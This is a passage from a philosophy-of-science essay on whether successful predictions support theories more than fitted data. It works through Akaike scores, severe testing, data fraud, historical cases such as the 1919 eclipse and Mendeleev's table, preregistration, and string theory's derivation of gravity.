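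In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for it. A model, in his sense, is a family of curves, such as all straight lines. To score a model, we find the curve in the family that makes the data most probable and calculate

log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters.

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the data under this curve. It is usually negative, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. Higher scores are better, although many statisticians multiply the whole expression by −2 and look for the lowest number.

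The engineer might compare these two models:

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | −100 | −102 |
| Sixth-degree polynomial | 7 | −97 | −104 |

The best polynomial's log-likelihood is three points higher than the best line's, so it makes the data about twenty times as probable (e³ ≈ 20). But three points don't make up for its five extra parameters, so the line scores better. The polynomial would need a log-likelihood above −95 to beat the line.

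The score estimates a model's *predictive accuracy*, which is its average log-likelihood on fresh data from the same source as the data used to fit it. Akaike proved that for large data sets, the score equals this accuracy on average.

Hitchcock and Sober used the score to work out when prediction matters. In their example, Penny proposes a theory after seeing the first part of a data set, and then predicts the rest very accurately. Annie sees the whole set before she proposes a theory that fits it. If they propose the same theory, it makes no difference who proposed it or when. If their theories differ and we can calculate both scores, we should compare the scores. History matters if we don't know what the theories are or how the two women arrived at them. Penny's success is then evidence that she didn't overfit the early data, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober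 suggest that accommodation is a faulty method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, but they don't say how often this happens.

Annie has an advantage too, since she used more data. If both women were careful, her estimates should be more accurate. Syrjänen accepts that overfitting and similar problems are real but doesn't think they give a general reason to prefer prediction. Where prediction does help, he thinks accommodating more data can often offset that advantage.

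Douglas and Magnus object that the score depends on assumptions that may not hold, and that it concerns the step from raw data to a pattern, not the step from a pattern to a theory or framework. A close fit to noisy data also isn't always harmful. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the distinction between "benign" and "catastrophic" overfitting and quotes Mikhail Belkin's remark that fitting noisy data exactly does not necessarily lead to poor predictions.

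Many known properties contain no noise. The statement that Mars sometimes moves backwards has no measurement error, so nobody can overfit it in the strict sense. The nearest equivalent to overfitting is a framework with so many open choices that one of them was bound to give the property. Hitchcock and Sober suggest treating such choices as adjustable parameters. They compare the claim that the Sun or the Earth is at the centre to a model whose adjustable parameters are the details of the orbits. But the open choices in a framework are much harder to count than the terms in a polynomial.

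### Hiding the parameters

In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober noticed a way to cheat when models are scored by log-likelihood minus the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the best cubic curve for some data has a log-likelihood of −98. The family of cubics has four adjustable parameters, so it scores −102. But if we call the best cubic a new model, that model contains only one curve, so it has no adjustable parameters and scores −98. Anyone can do this with any data, and if we allow it, the score just picks the curve that fits best.

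The model's description does not reveal the cheating. In *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022) imagine a scientist who had theoretical reasons for considering exactly that curve before she saw the data. Her model, data and score are the same as the cheater's, but her score is impressive.

They tested this with ten million sets of 100 data points, generated by adding random errors to a known curve. For each set, they found the best cubic and treated it as a model with no parameters. The score overstated its predictive accuracy by 4.00 points on average, which is exactly the penalty they had avoided by counting no parameters. Then they fixed a single curve for all the sets and picked out the sets whose best cubic lay close to it. In these, the fixed curve scored 3.22 points higher than the family of cubics on average, and only 0.43 of this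 was error. But they had chosen a fixed curve close to the true one, so the simulation shows how the score behaves when a scientist had good reasons for her curve rather than just a hunch.

The score can be right on average and still mislead us here. Forster and Sober give the example of a kitchen scale that reads 7 kilograms. Someone tosses a coin, then adds 10 kilograms to the reading for heads or subtracts 10 for tails. The result is still right on average over many tosses, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that 17 kilograms is too much. Similarly, someone who knows that a modeller picked her curve by looking at the data knows that its score is probably too high.

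Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that we can safely balance simplicity against fit only if we have a reason, independent of the current data, for considering each model. Scientists can break this rule by designing a model around the data or by adding candidates too freely, even if they list every candidate beforehand. A Bayesian version of the problem has the same solution. If nobody had any reason to single out one curve from infinitely many, its prior probability was zero, and no amount of fit can raise that probability.

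Fatollahi and Alishahi argue that how a model was built doesn't change its score or its actual accuracy, but does tell us whether someone tailored it to get a high score. This is their answer to readers who object that a fact about the past can't change how good an estimate is. Their view is still a weak form of predictivism, because what matters is whether there was an independent reason, and a reader who knows the reason can judge it for herself.

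### Fitted data that support a theory well

In many cases nobody would ask for a prediction. In one of Hitchcock and Sober's examples, Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres on the tape, and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She used the reading to form her hypothesis, and it supports the hypothesis very well. It would be silly to make her guess the width first. The same is true of Howson's urn example, where someone estimates the share of black tickets from the draws. In both examples the background assumptions are secure and only one number is unknown.

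Deborah Mayo explains such cases with the idea of a *severe test*. A test of a hypothesis is severe to the extent that the hypothesis would be unlikely to pass if it were false. She uses this to answer Giere's defence of the null support thesis, which rests on the idea that a built-in fit was certain no matter what. Mayo points out that "no matter what" can mean two things:

- The hypothesis would fit whatever the data turned out to be.
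- The hypothesis would fit whether it was true or false.

Giere needs the second claim, but in general only the first is true. Suppose four students have test scores of 500, 540, 610 and 630. A teacher works out the average and proposes the hypothesis that it is 570. If the scores had averaged something else, she would have proposed that number, and it would have fitted just as well. But she could not have calculated 570 from these students' scores unless that was their average. The hypothesis has therefore passed as severe a test as there can be, even though she took it straight from the data.

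Her account also explains why some fitted hypotheses deserve suspicion. In 1959 the statistician Leslie Kish described a study that compared many aspects of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. If researchers check 100 unrelated pairs, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a "significant" correlation by luck, they have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Someone who searches the results for a link would therefore probably find one even if no real link existed. To know how severe the test was, we need to know how many pairs the researchers checked.

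According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo defines severity differently in these two examples. For the test scores, she asks whether this particular hypothesis would fit if it were false. For the infants, she asks how often the whole procedure would turn up some hypothesis that fits. Mayo replied in 2008 that both versions express a single idea. Even if she is right, we need to know what the researchers did to answer the question about the infants, while the hypothesis and the data are enough to answer the one about the test scores.

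Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a test was severe. In 1919 two British expeditions photographed stars during an eclipse to see whether the Sun bends their light by 1.75 arcseconds, as general relativity requires. Two sets of results supported the theory, and a third seemed to contradict it. The astronomers threw out the third because they decided the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks they used the evidence properly and that their explanation passed a severe test. Robert Hudson argued in 2003 that there were historical grounds for doubting it. He thinks building a hypothesis to fit the data is always a preliminary, though not conclusive, reason for suspicion.

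### Data that somebody may have doctored

Dellsén thinks that accommodation has an advantage of its own. A scientist who has already announced a hypothesis has a motive to make the data agree with it. She may do this deliberately or without realising it, as French physicists did when they reported seeing René Blondlot's non-existent "N-rays" after 1903. A scientist who collects the data first can choose a hypothesis that fits them.

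Scientists take seriously the possibility that data were altered to fit a theory, as the response to Mendel's pea experiments shows. Mendel's theory predicted three yellow peas for every green one, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that someone had falsified the data from most of the experiments, though he suspected an assistant rather than Mendel.

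To work out how much this matters, Dellsén uses a rule that Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence. If D means "the data are accurate", then

P(H) = P(H given D) × P(D) + P(H given not-D) × P(not-D).

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 if the data are accurate and 0.2 if they aren't. If we are 98 per cent sure of accommodated data and 90 per cent sure of predicted data, the hypothesis has a probability of

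0.6 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.592

when it accommodates the data, and

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.56

when it predicts them. The advantage is small here, but it grows with the risk of fraud. Dellsén cites a 2009 analysis of surveys in which about 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had.

Dellsén argues that accommodation is better in some cases and prediction in others. If we know how reliable a theorist's method is but not whether her data are sound, we should prefer accommodated data. If we know that the data are sound but not whether her method is reliable, we should prefer predicted data. If we know neither, each has an advantage, and there is no general way to tell which is greater.

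His argument hardly affects a property that everyone already knows about because, as he notes, fraud is less of a worry when other researchers can easily check the data. The argument also favors accommodation over advance prediction, but hardly over retrodiction. Whether a theorist accommodated the property or retrodicted it, the data existed before her theory did, so she couldn't have doctored them to support it.

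### A core chosen from many candidates

These arguments help with a case that we can miss by inspection alone. Suppose a theorist lists fifty possible cores for a framework. One is true, and all are equally probable at the start. Five entail a known property and the rest rule it out. He publishes one of the five and throws away the list.

A reader will find nothing wrong with his derivation, since the core entails the property without any free parameter or contrived assumption. Suppose she initially considers the core and a single rival equally likely, and the property has a probability of 1/10 if the rival is true. She will then be 91 per cent sure of the core once she takes the property into account. But the core was one of fifty candidates and started with a probability of only 1/50. The property rules out 45 of them and leaves five equally probable ones, so the published core has a probability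 of 1/5.

His success also doesn't show that he has a good method. If each false core had an independent 1/10 chance of entailing the property, someone with fifty false cores would have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Someone who arrived at a single false core for other reasons would have only a 10 per cent chance. In Mayo's terms, the theorist with the long list never put his framework to a severe test. He also had no reason to single out this core apart from the property, as Fatollahi and Alishahi would put it.

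The reader may be able to discover this without seeing the list. She can try to write down other cores that entail the property and look for a reason to prefer the published one. If she quickly finds four that seem just as good, she should divide her confidence among them. If the theorist can give a reason for his core that doesn't depend on the property, then the fifty candidates weren't equally probable, and it doesn't matter that he also had a list. But she may not think of the alternatives, and then she could learn something from the theorist's notes that she couldn't get from the theory.

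Often a whole field makes the choice. Fifty researchers may each propose a core for reasons unrelated to the property, and their colleagues then lose interest in the 45 that lack it. The founders of the five survivors can truthfully say that they never used the property. But if the fifty cores were equally probable to begin with, each survivor still has a probability of only 1/5. When a property is so familiar that nobody would publish a framework without it, the founder's biography won't reveal this selection, so we need to know how many other proposals there were and why people dropped them.

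### When to look at the history

The history of a theory should change our verdict only if it is a clue to something that bears on the theory's truth and that we can't check directly. We can usually ignore the history if we have the full derivation, can see which choices the framework leaves open, know the reasons for its core, and have compared it with its serious rivals. We are in that position with Copernicus and retrograde motion, and with Howson's urn. When we fit curves, the Akaike score can replace the history, provided that its assumptions hold and nobody chose the models by looking at the data.

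We need to know how a theory was built when some of this is hidden. We may not know how many hypotheses a researcher tried, which is one reason for preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before collecting the data). The theory may also be too complicated to inspect. Douglas and Magnus describe Paul Churchland's example of a neural network that learns to tell rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. If the network has too much internal structure, it can memorise the echoes in its training data. People can't easily tell from its internal connections whether it has done this, so they have to know which echoes it was trained on and test it on others.

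If a reader has already given a theory a low prior because it looks contrived, learning that its author fudged it is no reason to lower the prior again, since that would count the same fault twice. When nobody can find out whether a theory's builders used a fact, Douglas and Magnus suggest presuming that they did and asking how much the fact supports the theory as an accommodation.

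## How scientists and lay people have weighed predictions against fits

Philosophers who think predictions deserve extra credit often appeal to scientific practice. If good scientists have generally been more impressed by new facts than by old ones, that would be some reason to think new facts are better evidence. In the late 1980s the historian Stephen Brush began to check the claim about scientists by reading what physicists and astronomers wrote when they accepted a theory. Psychologists have since put a similar question to lay people.

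### The 1919 eclipse and Mercury

General relativity is a good test case because it both fit a known observation and predicted a new one. On 18 November 1915, the day Einstein presented his result for Mercury, he also predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, which nobody had measured. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced that photographs from that year's eclipse had confirmed the prediction, and Einstein became famous almost immediately.

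Experts nevertheless thought Mercury's motion was stronger evidence than the bending of light, according to *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* (Brush, 2010). Astronomers had spent decades looking for another explanation of Mercury's motion and had failed. They could match it by slightly changing the way gravity weakens with distance, but that spoiled the agreement for the other planets. The bending of light was new, so critics had only just begun to look for alternatives. Some suggested that an extended solar atmosphere refracted the light. Einstein's supporters answered that such an atmosphere would slow passing comets, which doesn't happen, but they needed a few years to rule out all the alternatives. Experts also thought Mercury tested a deeper part of the theory, since the Newtonian particle theory of light already gave half of the observed bending.

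So an old fact can have an advantage over a new one, because people have had longer to look for rival explanations. That advantage depends on somebody having looked, as astronomers had with Mercury.

Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, reads Brush as showing that scientists widely accepted general relativity before the eclipse. This seems too strong. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* says only that the Mercury result had given the theory considerable prominence by then. Brush himself says that the eclipse forced physicists who had ignored the theory to take it seriously, and that most astronomers accepted it only by 1930, after a second eclipse and further tests. The new prediction got people's attention even though experts didn't rate it as the better evidence.

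The comparison also can't isolate the effect of novelty, because the two successes faced different rival explanations and rested on data of different quality. Many astronomers suspected Eddington of choosing the photographs that suited him. Brush's finding refutes the claim that scientists always rank new facts above old ones, but novelty may still have had some influence on their judgment.

It is hard to believe that evidence supports a theory better just because it was found after the theory was proposed. Einstein's earlier theory predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by only 0.87 arcseconds, and a German expedition went to the Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of 21 August 1914. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and the Russians arrested the astronomers. With good photographs, they would have found twice the predicted bending. Einstein's 1915 theory would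 then have explained a known fact, although its equations could have been exactly the same, and the outbreak of war surely didn't make the theory better supported.

### What scientists' reactions can show

Brush noticed that physicists between the 1920s and the 1940s wrote of the "three predictions" of general relativity and counted Mercury's orbit among them. They used "predict" to mean "entail", so their use of the word doesn't reveal their views on novelty. He found one physicist, Arthur Compton, who openly asked for extra credit for novelty. In 1923 Compton confirmed that X-rays change wavelength when they bounce off electrons, as they should if light comes in particle-like quanta. He thought this deserved more credit than Einstein's account of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, because Einstein had, in his view, invented quanta to explain that effect,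 whereas the quantum theory had not been "especially designed" for the new one.

Neither physicists nor historians have taken up Compton's claim. Brush suggests this is because Einstein did not invent quanta to explain the photoelectric effect and because his equation for the effect was new. Compton was complaining about what the theory was built to explain, which is a separate matter from when people learned the facts.

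Even if scientists did consistently favour predictions, they might be wrong to do so. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld combined special relativity with Niels Bohr's model of the atom and predicted small shifts in the colours of light that atoms emit. Friedrich Paschen confirmed them the same year. Physicists treated this as important evidence for both theories until 1925, when the new quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's model. The successful prediction had therefore come partly from a false model, and Sommerfeld's formula turned out to follow from the new theory too, without any direct use of relativity.

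Scientists also accept theories for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, concludes that the first leading physicists to adopt special relativity did so mainly for its mathematical beauty. He also reports Frank Sulloway's analysis of 308 scientists, in which support for relativity correlated with age (−0.47), liberal social attitudes (0.38) and being a later-born child (0.19). A supporter's birth order doesn't make a theory more probable, so we need to know scientists' reasons before we can learn from their preferences how to weigh evidence.

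### New elements and a returning comet

Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table is the best historical case for giving predictions more weight than fits. Mendeleev arranged the known elements so that similar ones recur at regular intervals, and he left gaps for undiscovered elements. He described the expected properties of some of these, and chemists later discovered gallium, scandium and germanium, which matched his descriptions well.

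According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brush argued in 1996 that the novelty of these discoveries helped chemists to accept the periodic table. He had found no such effect for the bending of light, for theories of electrically charged gas in space, or for the revival of the big bang theory. His finding about Mendeleev is more credible because he didn't find a preference for new facts in every case he studied.

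In 2001 Eric Scerri and John Worrall argued, from a detailed study of Mendeleev's periodic table, that it didn't matter much when the facts became known. They took the case to support Worrall's view that what matters is whether someone needed a fact to build the theory. On that view, an element known for centuries can support the table as much as gallium, which Mendeleev predicted, as long as its place follows from the general scheme and nobody had to assign it separately. Barnes instead reads the case as showing that only the predicted elements could confirm the background beliefs that had led Mendeleev to his table.

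A chemist in 1870 may have wondered whether the pattern in Mendeleev's table was real or whether a clever man had found a way to arrange sixty-odd elements. Gallium helped answer that question because Mendeleev couldn't have arranged the table around an element that hadn't been discovered. Chemists who reasoned like this would have been impressed by the new elements even if they thought the date of a discovery didn't matter in itself. We would need very detailed records of their reasoning to tell them apart from chemists who simply liked new facts.

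The philosopher Peter Lipton offers Halley's comet as a further case. Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 followed similar paths. He concluded that they were a single comet and predicted it would return around 1758, which it did. As Rickles reports, Lipton thinks this one success far outweighed the three earlier appearances that Halley had accommodated. Brush replied that Lipton had given no historical evidence for this, and that scientists had already accepted the theory by the time the comet came back.

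By 1758 most astronomers had accepted Newton's theory of gravitation, so the comet's return could add little support for it. Halley's claim that the three earlier comets were the same comet was much less secure. He had got the idea from their three appearances, so a fourth on the same path at the right time was bound to strengthen it a great deal.

But the fourth appearance could have been a past one. Suppose Halley had formed his hypothesis and then found, in an old chronicle, a record of a comet on the right path about 76 years before the first of the three appearances that suggested it. This record would have supported his hypothesis about as well as the comet's return did, unless he had searched many chronicles for a match. Lipton's example compares one later test with the three original observations, so it doesn't show that the test had to concern something unknown.

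### An experiment with two doctors

*Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?* (Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado, 2023) reports the first test of lay people's intuitions about prediction and accommodation, an online experiment with 101 native English speakers. Each participant read about a patient, Mr Smith, who sees two doctors. One doctor hears his symptoms, diagnoses a disease called Ebrosis, and correctly predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 in a routine set of twenty will come back positive. The other doctor hears the same symptoms but already has the test results when he diagnoses a disease called Morinus. Neither doctor knows what the other said.

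Participants rated the probability of each disease and the reliability of each doctor from 0 to 100, and explained their ratings in writing. About half read about the predicting doctor first, but the order made no significant difference.

They rated the predicted diagnosis as more probable on average, but the result was shaky. The planned analysis gave a p-value of 0.068, which means that a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if people had no preference. A second analysis, better suited to the uneven spread of the answers, gave 0.019. The result for reliability was clearer, with a p-value of 0.003 on both analyses in favour of the doctor who predicted. Strittmatter then sorted the written explanations:

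| Which did the participant prefer? | When explaining probability | When explaining reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 29 | 33 |
| Accommodation | 13 | 11 |
| Neither | 59 | 57 |

So most people had no preference, and those who did favoured prediction by at least two to one. Many of the indifferent participants pointed out that both doctors had the same evidence. Of the 29 who favoured prediction, 25 credited the predicting doctor with greater knowledge, experience or trustworthiness. Of the 13 who favoured accommodation, most said a doctor should wait for the results before reaching a conclusion, and six worried that the predicting doctor would look for confirmation of what he already believed. Some of them may have thought he chose the tests, although they were told that every patient got the full set.

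These explanations fit weak predictivism much better than strong predictivism. Participants treated the prediction as a sign of how much the doctor knew, which they couldn't see directly. This was reasonable, because there are 1,140 ways to choose three tests out of twenty, and a doctor who picked at random would almost certainly have been wrong. The other doctor may have known just as much, but he had no chance to show it in the story.

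To test whether people value prediction in itself, researchers would have to show participants each doctor's full reasoning and medical knowledge. The two doctors should also give the same diagnosis, as Strittmatter and colleagues suggest for future work. In their experiment the diagnoses differed, so participants might have preferred one for reasons unrelated to timing. Strittmatter and colleagues also note that seeing the first doctor's success may have made the test results look more significant, which would have helped the second doctor too and reduced the difference between them. Each doctor also had only one success, which may impress people less than a long record.

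### Climate models fitted to past temperatures

Climate models contain quantities that theory and measurement don't fix precisely, such as how strongly airborne particles cool the Earth. Modellers can adjust, or "tune", these quantities until a model reproduces the temperature record, and then have to decide whether the match is evidence for the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued in 2013 that predictivism fails for climate models, while Mathias Frisch argued in 2015 that a weak form of it holds.

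The same data can be used both to tune a model's free parameters and to support the model. If six of one model's ten equally likely settings reproduce the temperature record but only two of another's ten do, modellers can use the record to choose which settings to keep, and it also favours the first model by 3 to 1.

A weak predictivist can accept this and still be wary, because a tuned model may match the past through errors that cancel out. Imagine that greenhouse gases have warmed the Earth by 1.0 degree in one model while particles have cooled it by 0.2, and that the figures in another model are 1.5 and 0.7. Both give the observed 0.8 degrees. If the warming effect then doubles while the cooling effect halves, the first model gives

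2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 degrees

and the second gives

3.0 − 0.35 = 2.65 degrees.

We can't tell from the past record which is right. Later temperatures could help, and so could old data of another kind, such as direct measurements of the particles. Real climate models are too complicated for most people to inspect, so it helps them to know which data the modellers used for tuning. But they need a test whose result the tuning didn't already determine, and old data can provide one.

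### Preregistration

Psychologists have started to build the distinction between prediction and accommodation into their procedures. When a large team repeated 100 published psychology experiments, it confirmed fewer than half of the findings. Many researchers blamed p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, and HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"), which is presenting a hypothesis as though one had it all along. Preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan before the study, is meant to expose both, since anyone can compare the plan with the finished paper.

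Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, argues that predictivists of every kind have a reason to support it. Strong predictivists get a way to tell real predictions from accommodations in disguise. For weak predictivists, the benefit depends on what they think prediction is a sign of:

- On Maher's view it is a sign of a reliable method. A laboratory that publishes only its successes looks more reliable than it is, but its preregistrations also include the failures.
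- On Lange's view it is a sign that a theory's claims belong together. Choi imagines a paper that reports 20 coin tosses in a perfect alternating pattern. The plan was for 35 tosses, so the author may have left out those that broke the pattern.
- On Mayo's view it is a sign of a severe test. The plan helps readers to judge how easily the hypothesis could have failed.

Worrall's view is a harder case, because he thinks we can tell from a developed theory whether anyone needed the data to build it. Choi replies that this doesn't work in young fields, where a theoretical reason is always available. In an example from Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to do better on maths problems about different subjects. If the effect appears only in men, she can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only in women, that women are more sensitive to context.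 A plan would show whether she had chosen one of these explanations before she saw the data.

Choi explains convincingly why predictivists should want preregistration, but it works only if researchers stick to their plans, and studies have found that they often don't. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, concludes that it also doesn't help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense when researchers may deviate from the plan. Choi admits that innocent changes, such as a smaller sample after a funding cut, make suspicious ones harder to spot.

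Choi also uses preregistration to answer Dellsén's claim that scientists have less motive to doctor accommodated data. A researcher who has committed to an analysis has less room to manipulate the results, and journals that ask for a plan often ask for the raw data too, which helps others detect fraud. A reviewer objected that fraud is then easier to detect because of the open data, not the preregistration. Choi accepts this but thinks it is enough if the two usually go together.

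None of this can help with a property that everybody already knows, because any plan would be written after the property became known. The framework's supporters can still write down its other consequences before checking them.

### Whether predicted results hold up better

If researchers fudge and overfit when they know the data in advance, predicted findings should turn out true more often than accommodated ones. In 2023 Syrjänen asked whether a theory is better confirmed by fitting data "not used in its construction", as Rubin words it, than by fitting data it was designed to fit. Syrjänen answered that recent evidence from the sciences shows little difference.

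Some of the evidence Choi collects supports the same conclusion. One study looked for signs that preregistration reduces p-hacking and HARKing and found none. Another team reported that preregistration and other careful practices had led to highly replicable findings, but the journal retracted the paper. Critics had pointed out that the team had no control group and had not preregistered its main claim about preregistration.

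Replication rates don't settle the matter. Besides the figure for psychology, Choi gives less than half for cancer biology, about 61 per cent for economics and about 70 per cent for experimental philosophy. These figures compare fields rather than methods, and nobody knows how many of the original hypotheses the researchers really had in advance.

That uncertainty also weakens the case for saying that there is no difference. Suppose 70 per cent of truly predicted findings replicate and only 40 per cent of accommodated ones do, but a third of the findings under each label belong under the other. The findings labelled "predicted" will then replicate

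2/3 × 70 + 1/3 × 40 = 60 per cent

of the time, and those labelled "accommodated" 50 per cent of the time. A real difference of 30 points has shrunk to 10, which a small study could easily miss.

The best evidence for a difference comes from Registered Reports. For these, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone collects the data. Two reviews found that they report positive results less often than ordinary papers do. One explanation is that ordinary papers test safer hypotheses with better methods, but they would have to be implausibly good. If 90 per cent of a field's hypotheses were true, its studies detected 90 per cent of real effects, and 5 per cent of false hypotheses passed by luck, the share of positive results would be

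0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 81.5 per cent.

According to Choi, one of the reviews calculated that ordinary papers would need to exceed 90 per cent on both counts to explain the gap.

Ordinary papers do have a problem, then, but it may not be accommodation. Registered reports stop researchers from changing their hypotheses and journals from rejecting disappointing results. Ordinary preregistration does only the first, and by one estimate nearly half of the preregistered studies in a large public archive remain unpublished. The evidence supports Syrjänen in that nobody has isolated a general advantage of prediction, but it is too weak to show that there isn't one.

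*HARKing* offers a reason to expect mixed results. It uses a standard model of significance testing to argue that forming a hypothesis after seeing the data can make findings either less or more reliable, depending on how probable such hypotheses were to begin with. For example, suppose a test detects 80 per cent of true hypotheses and passes 5 per cent of false ones. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05, or 16:

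| When and how researchers chose the hypothesis | Odds before the test | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, with some support | 1 to 4 | 80% |
| Afterwards, because it fitted | 1 to 32 | 33% |
| Afterwards, but with strong independent grounds | 1 to 1 | 94% |

Keynes said something similar about hypotheses drawn from the data. However, the table's figures depend on false hypotheses passing only 5 per cent of the time, and they pass more often if researchers search for a hypothesis that fits, as in the study of infant training that Kish described.

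## Gravity in string theory: the steps applied

String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings. In 1996 Edward Witten, its best-known supporter, wrote in *Reflections on the Fate of Spacetime* that it has "the remarkable property of predicting gravity". He meant that it requires a massless particle of spin 2 whose interactions at long distances match those of gravity in general relativity. In *My Encounter with String Theorist and Naïve Realist Edward Witten*, the journalist John Horgan recounts pressing him in 1991 on whether anyone could test the theory. Witten answered that it had predicted gravity, though this was "properly speaking, a post-prediction", because the experiment came before the theory.

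Witten conceded only that people knew about gravity first. Gravity could still be either a retrodiction or an accommodation.

### Why a closed string contains a graviton

Physicists expect gravity to come in particles, as light does, and call them gravitons. Nobody has detected one, so the known property is the force of gravity. String theorists derive it in two stages, first the graviton and then its behaviour.

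A particle's spin describes how its state changes when we rotate it. A light wave has a direction, like an arrow, and looks the same only after a full turn, so its particles have spin 1. A gravitational wave stretches space along one line and squeezes it along another. It looks the same after half a turn, so the graviton has spin 2.

A string can vibrate in many ways, and from a distance each vibration looks like a different kind of particle. On a closed string, which forms a loop, waves run round in both directions. Quantum mechanics allows only whole units of vibration, and both directions must carry the same number of units, N. According to *Lectures on String Theory* (2009), the particle's mass M is given by

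M² = (4/α′)(N − a)

where α′ is a constant that sets the size of the strings, and a comes from the energy that a quantum string has even when it is as still as possible.

The graviton is a state with N = 1. It has one unit of vibration in each direction around the loop, and each unit acts as a vector, with spin 1. *String Theory, Unification and Quantum Gravity* (2012) explains that combining the two units gives several states, including one with spin 2.

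This state is massless if a = 1. It has to be massless because, in a spacetime of D dimensions, the string vibrates only along the D − 2 directions at right angles to its motion, which is correct for a particle that always moves at the speed of light. A massive particle can be at rest, and then all D − 1 directions of space are alike for it, so it would need vibrations along every one of them. A rough calculation gives a = (D − 2)/24, which equals 1 only if D = 26. In versions that also contain matter particles such as electrons, a similar argument gives D = 10.

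In four dimensions the formula would give a = 1/12, and the N = 1 state would have a mass. But the theory would then conflict with relativity. *Topics in String Theory and Quantum Gravity* stresses that the graviton depends on having the right number of dimensions and seems to be absent otherwise.

### From the particle to general relativity

In 1939 Fierz and Pauli found that Einstein's equations for weak gravity in empty space are the equations of a massless spin-2 field, as *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics* (2019) recounts. It is harder to work out how such a field affects other things, because its equations can produce states with negative probabilities, which make no sense. These states disappear only if the field responds to a conserved quantity, and the suitable one is energy and momentum. Everything has energy, so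 the field acts on everything, as gravity does.

The field also has energy, so it must act on itself. That interaction has energy too, which requires a further interaction, and so on. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) credits Stanley Deser, following Richard Feynman, with showing that this endless series adds up to general relativity.

The argument assumes special relativity, stability, and energies low enough that only the simplest interactions matter. Physicists who use it without string theory also need an observation, such as the bending of light, to show that gravity has spin 2 rather than spin 0. String theorists don't need that observation because they calculate the spin from their theory.

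This argument may have a gap. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) holds that Deser proved only that the series can lead to general relativity, not that it must, and that the question is still open after a challenge by Padmanabhan. But string theorists have other ways to reach the same result. They can calculate how the spin-2 particles scatter off each other and compare this with general relativity. They can also put a string in a curved spacetime and show that the theory stays consistent only if the spacetime obeys Einstein's equations plus tiny corrections. According to Witten (2015), in *What every physicist should know about string theory*, the underlying reason is that any small change in the shape of spacetime is itself a state of the string.

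Most of these calculations assume that strings interact weakly in a nearly flat spacetime. *Simplicial Gravity and Strings* (2011) remarks that it is somewhat hard to imagine building a black hole out of many gravitons in flat space.

With the premises written out, the derivation looks like this:

1. The basic objects are strings, and they obey relativity and quantum mechanics (core).
2. They interact weakly in a nearly flat spacetime (auxiliary assumption).
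3. All but three dimensions of space are too small to notice (auxiliary assumption).
4. The strings have a particular tension (fitted parameter).

The first two premises give a force that obeys general relativity in ten dimensions, where gravity would weaken with the eighth power of distance. Deriving the inverse-square law requires the third premise, and deriving the strength of gravity requires the fourth.

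### An unwanted particle

String theory grew out of attempts in the 1960s to explain the strong nuclear force, not gravity. The strong force acts on protons, neutrons and related particles called hadrons. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano guessed a formula for how hadrons scatter, and in 1970 Nambu, Nielsen and Susskind independently realised that it describes strings. Schwarz (2024) writes in *From Hadrons to Gravitons via Strings* that the appearance of gravity and extra dimensions "came as a complete surprise to everyone who was involved".

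It was also a nuisance, since no hadron is massless. John Schwarz recalls in *The Early Years of String Theory* (2007) that the massless particles bothered him and his colleagues more than the theory's other faults. From 1972 to 1974 they tried to modify the theory to give these particles mass. Some attempts partly succeeded, but none was entirely consistent, mainly because the changes brought back the negative-probability states.

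These failures are unusually good evidence that the core entails the particle, because experts who badly wanted a version without it spent two years trying to build one.

By then physicists had found a convincing theory of the strong force, quantum chromodynamics, and most of them had dropped strings. In 1974 Schwarz and Joël Scherk asked whether the unwanted particle could be the graviton. Schwarz says that success was inevitable, because general relativity was the only consistent possibility at low energies, and that the hard part was asking the question. Tamiaki Yoneya had reached the same result somewhat earlier. Scherk and Schwarz also proposed strings as a unified theory of all forces, which *Status of Superstring and M-Theory* (2008) notes that Yoneya did not do. Over the next decade, others cited their paper only about 20 times.

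Nobody used gravity to build the mathematics of string theory. Gravity is therefore a clearer case of prediction than Mercury's orbit, which Einstein had hoped for years to explain. *Is String Phenomenology an Oxymoron?* (2016) says that string theory predicts gravity in the sense that the particle that carries it is "an output rather than an input of the theory".

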